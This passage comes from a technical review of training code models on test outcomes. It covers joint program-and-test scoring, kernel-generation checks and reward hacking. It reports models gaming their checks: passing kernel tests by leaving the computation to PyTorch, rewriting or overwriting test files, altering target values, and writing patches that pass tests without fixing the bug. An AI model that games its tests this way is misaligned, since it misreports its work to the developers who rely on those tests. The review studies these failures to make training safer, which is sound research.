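Suppose programs A and B pass tests 1 and 2, while program C passes tests 1 and 3. Requiring a full pass would reject all three programs, and counting passed tests would produce a tie. With $d = 0.5$ for easier arithmetic, every program scores 1.5 after the first round, while tests 1, 2 and 3 score 2, 1.5 and 1. After the second round, A and B score 2.5 and C scores 2.25. Test 1 doesn't affect the order because every program passes it. The method ranks C last because fewer programs pass test 3 than test 2, which is a mistake if test 3 is correct and test 2 is wrong.

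On HumanEval, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the programs' true accuracy, compared with 0.77 for the number of passed tests and 0.61 for an all-or-nothing filter. The choice of scoring method also affected training results. The table gives HumanEval scores for a DeepSeek-Coder model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| How the training programs were chosen | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
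| Before training | 31.5% | 28.7% |
| Random pairs | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| Passed all tests or failed | 34.8% | 29.9% |
| Most and fewest tests passed | 37.2% | 31.1% |
| Joint scoring | 42.1% | 38.0% |
| Best program by joint scoring, fine-tuning only | 39.0% | 35.4% |

Much of the gain probably came from imitation, because the stronger DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote all the programs and fine-tuning on its best ones worked nearly as well as DPO. The ranking still contributed, since every DPO run in the table used programs from the same source.

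Even these labels seem to have included some false passes. CodeDPO raised StarCoder2's score by 12.8 points on HumanEval but by only 4.3 on HumanEval+, which has stronger tests. For the other seven models in the main comparison, most of the improvement also appeared on HumanEval+.

### Programs that pass without doing the task

More test cases don't help when a program returns the right output in a forbidden way. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write GPU kernels (small programs that run calculations on graphics processors) in the Triton language. Their tests compare a kernel's output with that of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A model can pass by using PyTorch for the calculation and adding a Triton kernel that only copies data.

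To earn a reward for correctness, a program had to clear several checks:

1. A rule-based check looks for code marked as a Triton kernel.
2. Further rules confirm that the program calls the kernel and flag calculations left to PyTorch. A language-model judge also compares the program with the task.
3. The program must compile and match the reference output on five random inputs.

Failing any of these gives a reward of zero. The next table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts, with and without the functionality checks in step 2. Level 1 tasks need a single operation, and level 2 tasks combine several.

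| Model | Level 1, without | Level 1, with | Level 2, without | Level 2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B, no Triton training | 25% | 23% | 56% | 0% |
| KernelLLM, supervised only | 34% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| AutoTriton, supervised then online | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL, supervised stage | 60% | 54% | 67% | 13% |
| TritonRL, after online training | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

AutoTriton appears to solve almost every level 2 task, but almost none of its solutions are genuine. The untrained Qwen model already used such shortcuts, and KernelLLM used them after supervised training alone, so they can appear without online learning. TritonRL's checks kept online training from widening the gap between apparent and genuine solutions on level 2, but the gap stayed at 54 points.

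### Is selection less open to reward hacking?

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Miao and colleagues argue that DPO reduces this risk because the developer only has to say which of two programs is better, instead of designing a numerical reward rule that may be flawed. They didn't measure hacking, but their argument is somewhat convincing when DPO is compared with graded rewards. Under CodeRL's rule, a policy that can't solve a problem can still raise its reward from −0.6 to −0.3 by writing a program that catches every error and returns an arbitrary answer. With pass/fail pairs, a program that crashes and one that returns an arbitrary wrong answer are both rejected.

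However, PPO with a pass/fail reward doesn't give that partial credit either. DPO's labels come from the same tests, so an incorrect program that passes them can become the preferred example. The argument therefore supports using simple outcome labels instead of elaborate rules, regardless of the algorithm.

Training on selected samples teaches the model any exploits among them, but in theory it doesn't make exploits more common relative to real solutions. If 20% of the samples solve a problem and 1% cheat, a perfect fit to the passing samples gives about 95% solutions and 5% cheating, and another round doesn't change that split. The danger comes from problems the policy can't solve, where only exploits pass. A trick such as overwriting the tests also works on every problem, whereas a real solution works on one, so the model may generalise the trick more easily.

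Online learning can also develop exploits that the starting model couldn't carry out. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models trained on LeetCode problems could rewrite the tests that determined their reward. Most early attempts failed because the models' programs couldn't pass the new tests they wrote, but the hacking strategy changed as training continued. A single round of selection would have discarded the failed attempts, leaving the model no chance to improve on them.

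*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studied both stages in one small environment. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both its answer file and the file that tests the answer. A separate check, hidden from training, records whether the answer is actually correct.

The fine-tuning set contained the 15,599 solutions that passed, out of about 16,000 collected from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these were cheats, such as solutions that rewrote a test to always return true. Fine-tuning on this set left the student models' hacking rate near zero, but GRPO then raised it to over 96% for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. Without the fine-tuning stage, neither of these two models learned to hack under GRPO.

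Selection thus taught the model a habit that only became visible during online training. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model never learned to cheat, even after the same fine-tuning. Two of eight models learned to hack from online training alone, without having seen any examples. One of them changed the target number to match an expression it could compute, whereas the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the tests.

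The hacking rate also depended on the proportion of cheats. With 2,000 examples in every run, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were cheats, and at roughly 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% were. These figures don't apply directly to ordinary false passes, because a model trained on a program with an accidental bug doesn't learn a trick that works elsewhere.

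Khalifa and colleagues come closest to comparing hacking under selection and online learning, but their selection stage used one round of a teacher's answers, and their online stage used GRPO rather than PPO. None of these experiments trained the same model on the same flawed tests with both repeated selection and PPO. A single round of selection is plausibly safer than online learning, but this is unproven. Repeated selection from the model's own samples could lose much of that advantage, because each round gives the model another chance to find exploits.

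Stronger policies are likely to increase the risk under either method. Rajan asked models to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving them. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0% when it couldn't see part of the reference fix. Models cheat much less often when they aren't asked to. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, an attacker found exploits for 8.0% of the tasks, but Rajan confirmed only 0.9% of the leading models' passing patches as wrong.

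The one practical advantage of selection is that a developer can inspect the whole training set before the model learns from it. Rajan's first audit of the SWE-smith data cost about $46 in model calls, and later work produced new tests that caught 290 of the 324 wrong fixes eventually found. In online training, the model writes the programs during the run, so the developer has to improve the tests in advance or check samples as they arrive.

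### Speed, readability and security

Tests seldom check whether a program is fast, easy to maintain or secure. Speed is the easiest of these to add, because programs can be timed while the tests run. CodeDPO treats the tests that the top-ranked program passes as credible, times the candidates on them, and adds 21,000 pairs of faster and slower programs to its 93,000 correctness pairs. On problems that the models solved both before and after training, this made their programs 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast.

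Training on tests alone can make repairs harder to review. In code-repair experiments by Zhan and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model left 30.6% of already correct programs unchanged before training, 19.3% after GRPO, and 34.9% after RFT, which favored small edits. Online learning can also favor small edits. Adding edit quality to its reward lowered the average number of lines changed per repair from 13.8 to 3.0, with no loss in pass rate.

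Tests can miss security flaws because an insecure program may behave correctly for every ordinary user. One accepted patch in the SWE-smith data removed the HTTPS and signature checks from a login service. CodeDPO (Zhang et al.) leaves readability and security to future work, but suggests using language-model judges for readability and automated vulnerability scans for security. A ranking loss could use these results without a new numerical reward, by placing an insecure program that passes the tests below a secure one.
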